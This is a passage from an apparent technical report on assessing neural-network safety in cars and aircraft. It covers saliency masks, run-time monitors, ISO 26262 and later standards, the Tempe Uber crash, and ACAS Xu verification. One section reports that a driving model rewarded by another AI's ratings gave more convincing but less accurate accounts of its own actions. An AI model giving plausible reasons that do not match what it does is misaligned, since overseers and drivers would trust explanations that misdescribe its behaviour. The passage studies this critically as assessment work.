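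Clustering is also used to judge tests. *CAFD* (2026) presents a method for detecting faults with vision-language models, and counts clusters of failures as well as single failures because one fault can cause many failures. By that count, SMIRK's extra misses of the construction worker might be a single fault. But the count depends heavily on the clustering method. For the network that detects glasses, HUDD produced 14 clusters and SAFE produced two. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) compares 99 ways of combining the components of such tools. An assessor who receives a list of root causes should therefore ask which combination produced it and whether another would have given a different list.

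## Explaining a steering network while the car drives

Schwalbe's rule check is fast enough to run in a moving car. NVIDIA also needed a method this fast to see what its steering network was responding to while the car was driving.

That network, PilotNet, turns an image from a front-facing camera directly into a steering command. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes its nine layers. The first normalises the image, five convolutional layers extract features, and three fully connected layers turn the features into a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A straight road should give 0, and a bend with a radius of 50 m should give 0.02. NVIDIA trained the network on camera images paired with a human driver's steering, and on altered images in which the car seemed to have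 drifted, paired with the steering that would bring it back.

PilotNet is small, with about 250,000 weights according to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019). But it has no hand-written rule about lane markings that an assessor could inspect. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) calls PilotNet a research system and describes a later version that outputs a planned path instead of a steering angle.

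### From feature maps to a mask

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, started from an intuition about convolutional networks: deeper layers hold less irrelevant information, but their feature maps are coarser. Their method uses the deep maps to choose what matters and the shallow maps to locate it:

1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one map.
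2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the one before it, using a filter whose weights are all 1.
3. Multiply the two maps, position by position.
4. Enlarge the product and multiply it by the next averaged map, and so on back to the image.
5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. This is the mask, which the engineer lays over the camera image.

Suppose a lane line and a crosswalk line both have an average activation of 0.6 in a shallow layer. If the enlarged deeper map has 0.9 at the lane line and 0.05 at the crosswalk, multiplying the two maps gives 0.54 and 0.03, so the lane line stays visible in the mask and the crosswalk almost vanishes.

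The method is fast because it reuses feature maps the network has already computed for steering and averages them into one map per layer. On a laptop graphics processor, computing a mask took 2.0 milliseconds on average. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the heatmap method in HUDD, took 24.6 milliseconds and produced similar pictures.

This speed comes from leaving things out. In the paper's mathematical analysis, the contribution of a pixel X to the last convolutional layer is:

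γ(X) × Σ_P Π_e wₑaₑ / (aₑ + bₑ)

Here γ(X) is the pixel's value, and the sum runs over all paths P from the pixel to that layer. Each connection e on a path has a weight wₑ and leads to a unit with activation aₑ and bias bₑ. VisualBackProp computes a value proportional to γ(X) × Σ_P Π_e aₑ, which omits the weights and biases. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small in practice when the filters are small. But VisualBackProp can still count a connection with a weight of zero, which contributes nothing in the first formula.

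For a safety assessor, a bigger problem is that the method leaves out the three fully connected layers, which turn features into steering. Replacing all their weights with random numbers would make the steering useless but leave the mask unchanged. The mask can therefore show what the convolutional layers pass on, but not what the rest of the network does with it. Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test would expose this in its first stages, because it starts at the output.

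### What the masks highlighted

In the 2017 examples, the masks highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. On a road without markings they highlighted parked cars, and elsewhere they highlighted roadside grass. They mostly left out a crosswalk line, which has little to do with steering. In the test car, the mask highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle. As far as the team knew, the training data contained no vehicles of that kind.

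The 2016 paper also shows less reassuring cases from two other steering networks. In one image, the mask highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings. In a sharp turn, one network's steering was wrong by about 21 degrees, and the mask showed that the network had found only a poor visual cue. A designer could use both observations to decide which training images to add.

Bojarski and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted regions affect the steering. They moved those regions sideways in 200 images while keeping the rest of each image still. PilotNet's steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image, while moving only the background had a much smaller effect. The test uses PilotNet's actual output, so it includes the fully connected layers that the mask ignores.

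The test is good evidence that PilotNet usually steers by something in or near the highlighted regions. It identifies that something less precisely, because the team first widened the regions by 30 pixels. If the image is 66 pixels high, as in one later version of PilotNet, a thin horizontal line halfway up becomes a band covering nearly the full height. The team did not compare the result with the effect of moving random regions of the same size. They report the median change over the 200 images, which can be the same whether the test fails on two images or on 80.

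The 2016 paper presents VisualBackProp as a debugging tool. The 2017 paper gives two purposes: to help improve PilotNet and to "create trust" that it attends to the essential cues. An assessor might share the second aim but would want to know how often the network attends to the wrong cue, which neither paper measures.

### A time budget

A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Suppose one pass through the network takes 5 milliseconds and the car travels at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). The table shows the extra time each method takes if the passes run one after another. The backward calculation of a gradient counts as one pass, Integrated Gradients uses 50 steps, and LIME uses 1,000 altered images.

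| Method | Extra passes | Extra time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBackProp | Less than 1 | Under 5 ms | Under 0.15 m |
| Gradient | 1 | 5 ms | 0.15 m |
| Integrated Gradients | 100 | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Uncertainty estimate from 128 passes | 128 | 0.64 s | 19 m |
| LIME | 1,000 | 5 s | 150 m |

Only the first two methods finish between frames. The other three would be much faster on hardware that can run many passes at once, because their passes mostly don't depend on one another. The 128-pass method comes from *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018), which copied each image 128 times and processed the copies as one batch. A desktop PC kept up with a driving simulator that sent six frames a second, so each batch took no more than about 0.17 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres a second would travel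 at most about 5 metres in that time, compared with 19 metres if the passes ran one after another.

They chose 128 passes to match their training batch size, but fewer may be enough. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) used 16 on a Donkey Car, a small self-driving model car, and processed about 20 images a second with limited graphics memory.

Running passes in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation. At 30 frames a second, 128 passes per frame is 3,840 passes a second, on a computer that also has to run the car's other software. Mohseni and colleagues object to the 128 passes because of the computation and delay. Their objection is reasonable for a car with little spare computing power, but it doesn't show that the method is too slow in general. Explaining only one frame a second would reduce the computation, but it could miss an important frame.

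### Explanations for drivers

Even an explanation that is ready in 2 milliseconds helps a driver only if the driver can read it and act on it in time. It must also be faithful, or the driver may act on wrong information. Developers can meet any one of these demands without meeting the others.

NVIDIA's test car showed the mask on a screen below the windscreen. If a driver needs 1.5 seconds to understand a mask and take the wheel, a car at 30 metres a second travels 45 metres in that time, and the screen shows 45 more masks. The driver also has to look away from the road to see the masks.

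Short spoken messages are easier to use. *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo et al., 2015) tested them in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

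*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared the timing of explanations in a simulator study with 32 people. Explanations given before the car acted were associated with higher trust in the car and a stronger preference for it, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload. PilotNet would have trouble giving explanations in advance, because it outputs a steering angle for the current image and does not plan ahead.

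Both experiments suggest that people can use a short reason if it comes early enough. But the researchers controlled the events and the messages, so the experiments do not show what happens when the network's reason is wrong, in which case higher trust would make the driver less safe. Mohseni and colleagues suggest showing drivers a live display of the network's uncertainty, but leave a review of such designs to future work.

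### Monitors that only raise an alarm

A run-time monitor avoids much of the reading problem because it gives a warning instead of an explanation. In ordinary software, a monitor checks fixed rules, for example whether a sensor has stopped sending data. Mohseni and colleagues point out in their later survey that monitoring a neural network is different, because a network can give a wrong output with high confidence without any technical fault.

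Michelmore and colleagues built their monitor from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units and normally runs only during training. If it stays on while the car drives, each of the 128 passes through the network gives a slightly different answer, and disagreement among the answers is a sign of uncertainty. The team tested this on two networks based on PilotNet, one that outputs a steering angle and one that assigns probabilities to 200 narrow ranges of angles.

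For the second network, the best warning signal was mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate passes. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. If half the passes give a left turn a probability of 1 and the other half give a right turn a probability of 1, the averaged probabilities are 50:50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each pass has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. If every pass gives 50:50, the average entropy is also 0.69, so the mutual information is 0 even though the choice of turn is uncertain.

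On 200 images that the researchers labelled safe or unsafe by hand, mutual information had an AUC of 0.77. The spread of answers from the first network, whose output is closer to the original PilotNet's, had an AUC of only 0.64, not far above guessing. An assessor therefore could not assume that a monitor tested on one version of a network would work on another.

The team also tested whether the signal rose before crashes in the simulator. Three seconds ahead, mutual information was above the chosen threshold in 73% of the cases that ended in a crash and in 28% of those that did not. If 28% of ordinary frames set off the alarm, six frames a second would produce about 100 false alarms a minute, although many would be consecutive and a driver would hear them as one. The car in the tests drove at around 15 miles an hour, so the results provide little evidence about performance at motorway speeds.

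Another approach is to train a monitor on the driving network's past mistakes. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, recorded where a driving model's choices differed from a human driver's and trained a monitor to predict these differences, so that the car could warn the driver early.

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a version of PilotNet on 54,000 images. They then trained a second network of the same design, the student, to predict PilotNet's steering error using only the masks VisualBackProp produced from PilotNet. Because a well-trained network makes too few mistakes for the student to learn from, they produced the student's training masks with a weakly trained PilotNet. For comparison, they trained another student on the camera images.

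They counted a steering error of more than five degrees as unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe errors that each student detected:

| Steering-wheel angle | Student given masks | Student given camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The masks helped most on gentle bends, but even there the student missed 58% of the unsafe errors. The percentages are hard to judge because the paper gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that always raised the alarm would detect every unsafe error. The authors call the results preliminary. The weakly trained PilotNet may also make different mistakes from the network that drives the car.

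The design is still interesting because it uses an explanation method without needing a person to read the mask. The mask doesn't have to be faithful either, as long as it helps to predict errors, which an assessor can check by counting missed errors and false alarms. If each pass takes 5 milliseconds, as assumed earlier, steering, mask and student together take less than 15 milliseconds, well within the time for one frame.

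The car still needs a safe response to the alarm. If it hands control to the driver, the assessor has to ask whether three seconds is enough for someone who may not have been watching the road.

### Driving models that state reasons

Newer driving models can generate written explanations for their driving. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, generates a short explanation such as "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers", and then plans a path for about the next six seconds.

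The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. Writing the explanation of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 70 milliseconds, and the same model takes 29 without it. At 30 metres a second, the car travels 3 metres before the plan is ready instead of 0.9. NVIDIA considers 100 milliseconds fast enough for driving, although a camera at 30 frames a second takes three frames in that time. NVIDIA suggests that a future version could write reasons only in difficult situations. This would save computing in easy traffic, but the explanation would still delay the plan when the car has the least time to react.

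NVIDIA tested the model in 75 difficult simulated scenes against a version trained to plan paths without giving reasons. The model that gives reasons left the road in 11% of the scenes, compared with 17% for the other version. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but that difference is well within the margin of error. Learning to give reasons may have improved the driving, but this comparison can't show whether the reasons written in a particular scene caused the car's action.

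NVIDIA also measured whether the model's written reasons matched its planned path. A program converted the path into simple actions, such as braking gently or steering left, and compared them with the behaviour the text described. After the first stage of training on written reasons, the two matched in 62% of cases. NVIDIA then trained the model further, rewarding it for reasons that another AI model rated highly. The average rating rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of matches fell to 53%. Adding a reward for matching raised that share to 85%.

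The fall to 53% is a clear warning to an assessor, because training had made the explanations more convincing but less accurate about what the car would do. The rise to 85% is encouraging, though NVIDIA used the same kind of rule-based comparison to reward the model and to measure the result. A match between explanation and action also doesn't establish that the stated reason caused the action. The model could brake because of the car's recent motion and separately write a plausible sentence about a red light.

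Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, looked for such a gap in other driving models. They built a set of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasons and trained versions of the models with different parts of the information removed. Removing the reasons changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing data about the car's own motion and route lowered them a great deal. One model that received this data as text, without camera images or written reasons, planned at least as well as the full version. During planning, the models' attention also fell more on the motion and route data than on their own reasons.

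Song and colleagues conclude that the reasons are a by-product of training and do not determine the plan. Their results support this for the models they tested, which did not include Alpamayo-R1. But their main comparison is between separately trained models, and a model trained without reasons may learn another way to reach the same score, so equal scores don't show that a model trained with reasons ignores them.

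They also propose changing the motion data slightly and measuring how far the planning score falls, which requires no retraining. A large fall suggests that the model relies on that data as a shortcut. An assessor with access to the model's internal steps could test its stated reasons similarly by replacing "pedestrian crossing" with "road clear" before the model plans its path. If the path stays the same over many such changes, the reasons have little influence on it. If the car drives on towards the pedestrian, the reasons do influence the path, and a wrong one could cause a collision.

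## Applying the car safety standard ISO 26262 to neural networks

Carmakers already have a procedure for showing that ordinary software is safe. They follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 with hand-written programs in mind. It requires engineers to be able to trace every piece of safety-related software back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

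### From a hazard to a line of code

Under ISO 26262, engineers first list hazards, such as a car failing to brake for an obstacle. They rate the risk of each hazard and set a safety goal for it. The rating, called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), runs from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Every requirement derived from the goal inherits its rating, and a higher rating calls for stricter methods. For example, the standard recommends a redundant parallel system at level C and highly recommends one at level D.

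Engineers then refine the goal into requirements, a design and finally code. Diagrams of the process have the shape of a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements to the code, and the right arm runs back up through the tests, each level with the work it checks. A simple emergency brake might look like this:

| Left arm | Example | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Software safety requirement | Brake if an obstacle is less than four seconds from collision | Test the whole software against the requirement |
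| Architecture | One unit calculates the time to collision, another commands the brakes | Test the units together |
| Unit design and code | Divide distance by closing speed and compare the result with 4 | Test the unit with 3.9 and 4.1 seconds |

If an assessor asks why the code contains the number 4, an engineer can follow the chain back to the hazard. The safety case sets out this chain along with the test results.

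### Where "detect pedestrians" breaks the chain

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, looked for places where a machine-learning component doesn't fit the standard. An engineer can still trace a requirement to detect pedestrians up to the hazard of hitting someone. But below that requirement, the standard assumes a complete specification of what the component must do, and nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian.

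Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, show what happens when someone tries. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But this leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Nearly every pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, but so is a dustbin. The first description also depends on words such as "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to specify as "pedestrian". (Schwalbe's concept models avoid this by learning body parts from marked images.)

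Developers therefore use a training set in place of the specification. A training set covers only the examples in it, not every possible distance and speed as the four-second rule does. Training can't count as verification either, because it only fits the network to those examples. No weight in the finished network corresponds to the requirement the way the number 4 does.

Salay and Czarnecki would still allow neural networks, but only for tasks that nobody can fully specify. Detecting all pedestrians within 10 metres is such a task, but detecting obstacles within 10 metres is not, because engineers could program it using radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the car only has to avoid hitting people, a programmed obstacle detector is enough, since every pedestrian is an obstacle.

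For the remaining tasks, they ask engineers to write the strongest partial specification they can. The height limit is one example. Another is that shifting an image slightly should not change its classification. If F is the classifier and g shifts an image by one pixel, this means F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I. Developers can use such rules to generate training data, check the network's outputs while the car drives or, in some cases, attempt a formal proof.

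A partial specification can be easy to satisfy. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image satisfies both the height limit and the shift rule, so the assessor still needs tests to measure how many pedestrians it misses.

### Which of the standard's techniques still work

The software part of ISO 26262 lists techniques for design, verification and testing. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki counted 75, of which 34 apply to single units of software and the rest to the architecture. They assumed that programmers write the architecture and that machine learning appears only inside units, then sorted the 34 into three groups:

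| Group | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usable unchanged | The technique doesn't depend on how the unit works, or it has a direct equivalent for networks | Testing boundary values, fault injection |
| Usable if adapted | The purpose carries over but the procedure doesn't | Walk-through |
| Inapplicable | The technique concerns program code | Not using one variable name for several purposes |

About 40% of the 34 techniques (roughly 14) were inapplicable to neural networks. The rest were usable unchanged or after adaptation. Many of the techniques that the standard highly recommends are usable unchanged, but mostly at the lower ASIL ratings, where the risk is lower.

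In a walk-through, a programmer takes colleagues through the code step by step, and they look for mistakes in the logic. PilotNet's designers could show colleagues every multiplication, but they could not recognise a wrong weight. If the colleagues could follow the network's reasoning, they could find errors in it without a written specification, because everybody knows what a pedestrian looks like.

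Fault injection does not require engineers to understand how the network works internally. An engineer damages the network by cutting connections or changing weights at random, then checks whether the rest of the system can handle the damage. This tests how well the car tolerates a damaged network, but not whether the undamaged network detects pedestrians.

Salay and Czarnecki later put numbers on the loss. They gave each recommended method a weight of 1 and each highly recommended method a weight of 2, added up the weights of the methods that still apply, and divided by the total. Averaged over the four ASIL ratings, the scores were:

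| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the software | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without interpretability, an assessor loses about three quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing methods. This is a fairly direct reason for an assessor to want explanations. A pedestrian network lacks both interpretability and a complete specification. Any method that can be used when both are missing can also be used when only one is missing, so such a network can't score higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The scores depend on the two researchers' judgement of each method and don't measure how many faults each method finds.

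An explanation could make some of the lost ISO 26262 methods usable again only if it describes the network's actual reasoning. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish such explanations from justifications, which a model learns to produce by imitating the reasons people give, and they would not accept justifications as safety evidence. The written reasons produced by driving models such as Alpamayo-R1 would also have to describe the model's actual reasoning to count as evidence.

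They also propose two new requirements. Developers should find out why the network passed or failed each test, since a pass for the wrong reason is a hidden fault, as with the pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital. Developers should also show that every feature the network uses has a causal relation to the output, perhaps by having an expert review explanations from LIME. LIME seems inadequate for this second requirement, because an expert can judge whether the features it lists are relevant to pedestrians, but not whether the list matches the features the network uses.

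### The advice against end-to-end networks

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki recommend that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside components. They advise against using an end-to-end network such as NVIDIA's, which has no separate units for finding lanes or planning a path.

Assessors rely on components designed for particular jobs to understand a complex system piece by piece. An explanation method might find parts of a trained network that seem to do the same jobs, but nobody designed those parts, and retraining on slightly different data could rearrange them. Assessors might then learn little about the next version from assessing the current one. End-to-end training can also require far more data than training components separately, in some cases exponentially more.

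Dividing a system into components helps only if the components are small enough. A developer could nominally comply by calling one enormous network a component. ISO 26262 limits the size of components to prevent this, but it's hard to judge a network's complexity without being able to interpret it.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

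The system had separate stages. It detected an object, classified it, predicted its path and then planned the car's movements. It also recorded the results of these stages. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* how Uber replayed the sensor data at the investigators' request, so that they could build a timeline. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives these entries, among others:

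| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
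| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected the pedestrian in time but never classified her as one. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where she had been. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would move along the road, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. As a result, it repeatedly failed to predict that she would continue walking across the road.

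When the system finally detected the danger, a second rule delayed its response by one second. Uber had programmed this pause before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

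Based on the timeline, the car could probably have stopped within its normal braking limits if the system had kept the woman's earlier positions and correctly predicted her path 2.6 seconds before impact. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², increasing the braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. From about 20 m/s (45 mph), the car would have needed roughly 42 metres to stop, and it was then about 50 metres from her.

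The NTSB gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB also criticises Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little to keep operators attentive. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had warned the year before the crash that drivers may stop paying attention when automation seems capable, and that ISO 26262 did not treat this as a hazard because it involves no malfunction.

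Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### What the crash says about the advice

Investigators used the recorded stages to trace the failure to particular rules, which Uber could then change. Uber's later software keeps an object's history when the classification changes and brakes hard even when braking can only soften a collision. Nobody needed to explain why the classifier alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and the timeline doesn't show why. An explanation method might have helped if investigators had wanted to improve the classifier.

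This supports the advice to keep components separate, although the separate stages did not prevent the crash. The most damaging fault was in how one stage passed information to the next. An end-to-end network has no such handoff, and might have learned to follow a moving object without classifying it. It might also have failed to detect her, so one crash can't show which design is safer.

The separate stages also gave assessors a chance to find the problem before the crash. They could have asked what happens to an object's history when its classification changes, then tested the system with a person pushing a bicycle. Road experience was a poor substitute for this kind of review. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but even if no earlier trip had led to a collision with a pedestrian, those trips would be little evidence of how the system handled people crossing there at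 night unless many of them had involved such a crossing.

### What an end-to-end network would have to record

If an end-to-end network had been driving, a log of its outputs would show only that it kept steering straight and did not brake. Investigators would need enough information to run the network again:

- the complete sensor data for the last several seconds
- the exact weights and software version
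- anything the network had stored from earlier images, and any random numbers it used
- the original outputs, to confirm that the rerun matches

The car would not need to store the activity of every unit, because an exact rerun would calculate it again. Investigators could then edit the scene, for example by removing the bicycle, moving the woman to a crosswalk or making the street brighter, and see whether the network brakes. DeGrave and colleagues used the same approach when they swapped markers between X-rays.

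If the network braked once the bicycle was removed, investigators would know that the bicycle had contributed to the failure in that scene. Unlike Uber, they would still have no rule to correct, and they would have to test other scenes to find out how general the problem was. Editing sensor data can also make it unnatural and produce misleading results.

A developer could instead train the network to output a list of objects and predicted paths along with its driving commands. That would make the log easier to read, but the commands might not depend on the list. In Uber's system, the planning stage used the recorded classifications and paths as inputs, so the investigators knew they had influenced the car's actions. For an end-to-end network, the developer would have to demonstrate this influence by editing the list and showing that the commands change, just as an assessor could edit a driving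 model's stated reasons.

### Standards that address the gap

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It behaved dangerously while doing what its designers had programmed it to do. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so ISO developed a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as intended but isn't good enough for the situation. To apply it, engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and test the car in scenarios and on the road. Salay and Czarnecki noted that the 2018 draft covered limitations of machine learning but gave no guidance on developing the software itself. The standard, which ISO published in 2022, leaves manufacturers to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

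The broader standard UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, requires the developer of a self-driving vehicle to provide a safety case covering the whole vehicle, including its machine learning, and to have that case independently assessed. It first appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It does not prescribe an explanation method or a maximum failure rate.

AMLAS, the York method used for SMIRK, focuses on the machine-learning component. It provides templates for a safety argument and a process for collecting evidence at each stage, from safety requirements and data through training and verification to deployment. The developer sets the performance requirements. SMIRK's safety case shows that a developer can follow AMLAS without explaining any network outputs.

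Two further efforts, from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), apply beyond cars. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes methods for using AI in safety functions and for using conventional safety functions to control AI. The second approach resembles leaving Volvo's automatic braking switched on. TR 5469 also discusses explainability as one property that affects risk and describes verification techniques. But it is a technical report, and the certification company Nemko points out that such reports offer guidance and impose no requirements.

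Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, says these will cover processes, methods and techniques, and that engineers should use them with existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will give examples. Its committee draft was open for comment until April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

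*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) comes closest to addressing the gap that Salay and colleagues identified. It concentrates on machine learning and describes properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO's summary of the draft lists safety requirements, data quality, protection against failures, verification and the evidence for a safety argument. The published document does not cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail, so an assessor has to work out how the general advice applies to a pedestrian detector.

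| Document | Explanation | Verification | Pass mark | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | No required method | Tests of scenarios and of the vehicle on the road | Manufacturer sets it | Published 2022 |
| UL 4600 | No required method | Evidence in a safety case, independently assessed | None | Third edition 2023 |
| AMLAS | Not needed in SMIRK's case | Testing or formal verification | Developer sets it | Guidance, not a formal standard |
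| TR 5469 | Discussed as a property | Techniques described | None | Published January 2024 |
| TS 22440 | Not settled while in draft | Requirements planned | None announced | Part 3 in committee draft, April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No method named in its summary | Included in its framework | None named in its summary | Published December 2024, marked for revision February 2026 |

A single pass mark for all systems would be hard to justify. SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians may be acceptable for an emergency brake that gets many images of each person and has a driver as backup, but it would be a poor target for a car with no driver. A standard could still specify how to calculate a suitable limit from the risk and how much independent test data a developer needs to support it.

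ISO 26262 doesn't make clear how to treat a neural network's errors, because it has different rules for hardware and software errors. Hardware fails at random, so a very low failure rate is acceptable. Programmers can correct any software error they know about, so Salay and Czarnecki read the standard as requiring a careful assessment of every failed test. Under this reading, SMIRK's developers would have to examine all 165 images in which the first network missed a nearby pedestrian, even though the error rate was far below their limit. A tool that groups failures by likely cause could make this work manageable.

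The guidance is likely to become more specific. ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and a project to apply it to automotive examples began that June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. A worked example for a pedestrian detector could settle much of what assessors must now decide themselves, especially if it included the failed tests and the reasons for accepting them.

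## Formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Aviation engineers can say fairly exactly what a collision-avoidance system should do, whereas nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. The system's inputs are a few measured numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so a requirement can give a range for each. A solver can then try to prove that a network meets the requirement everywhere in those ranges. Researchers have tested such solvers since 2017 on the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

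### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu takes its advice from a table of scores that needs more than 2 GB of memory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the table is too big for current aircraft electronics, and that neural networks trained to imitate it did as well in simulation. The networks need less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified an early prototype of these networks.

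The system has seven inputs. Two of them, the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), select which of 45 networks to use. Each network has 300 rectifier units in six layers and about 13,000 weights, and takes the other five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the two aircraft's speeds. The network's five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees a second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees a second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

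An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but a network also produces outputs for inputs between those entries. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if these were all independent, representative and free of failures, the 3/N rule would only put the failure rate below two per million encounters.

Salay and Czarnecki would reserve neural networks for tasks that nobody can fully specify, but the lookup table already specifies this task. Networks are used here mainly to save memory, which can also be done in other ways. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table as a graph of yes-or-no tests.

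### Two of the properties

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two of them, in plain words, are:

- If the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never advises "clear of conflict".
- If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network advises either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again.

The solver takes each property's conditions as numbers. For the first property, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and on an almost opposite heading. The drone flies at 980 feet a second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn would change the drone's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. Proving this property therefore rules out a glaring mistake, but it doesn't show that the network warns early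 enough.

### Proof by bounds and cases

A solver searches for an input that violates the property. Showing that no such input exists proves the property, and the solver can do this by calculating with ranges of values instead of single inputs.

Take a tiny network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two rectifier units:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the property is y ≤ 1. The simplest method bounds each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it ignores that the two units can't both be 1 for the same x.

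Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem:

- If x ≥ 0, the first unit equals x and the second is 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, the first unit is 0 and the second equals −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every x, so y ≤ 1 holds throughout the range.

Newer solvers can often avoid the split by using better bounds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe a method that encloses each unit between straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives:

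y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, so the solver completes the proof without splitting. Separate ranges would not be enough because they don't record how each unit depends on x.

The lines are only approximations. At z = 0 a unit outputs 0, but the line allows values up to 0.5. In a network with many layers, these gaps can accumulate until the bounds are too loose and the solver has to split into cases.

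### How the number of cases grows

Each rectifier unit is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, giving 0. Each added unit can therefore double the number of cases, so the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network could give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Many combinations are impossible. In the tiny network, for example, the two units can't both be strictly active at once. The difficulty is ruling out large numbers of cases without checking them one by one.

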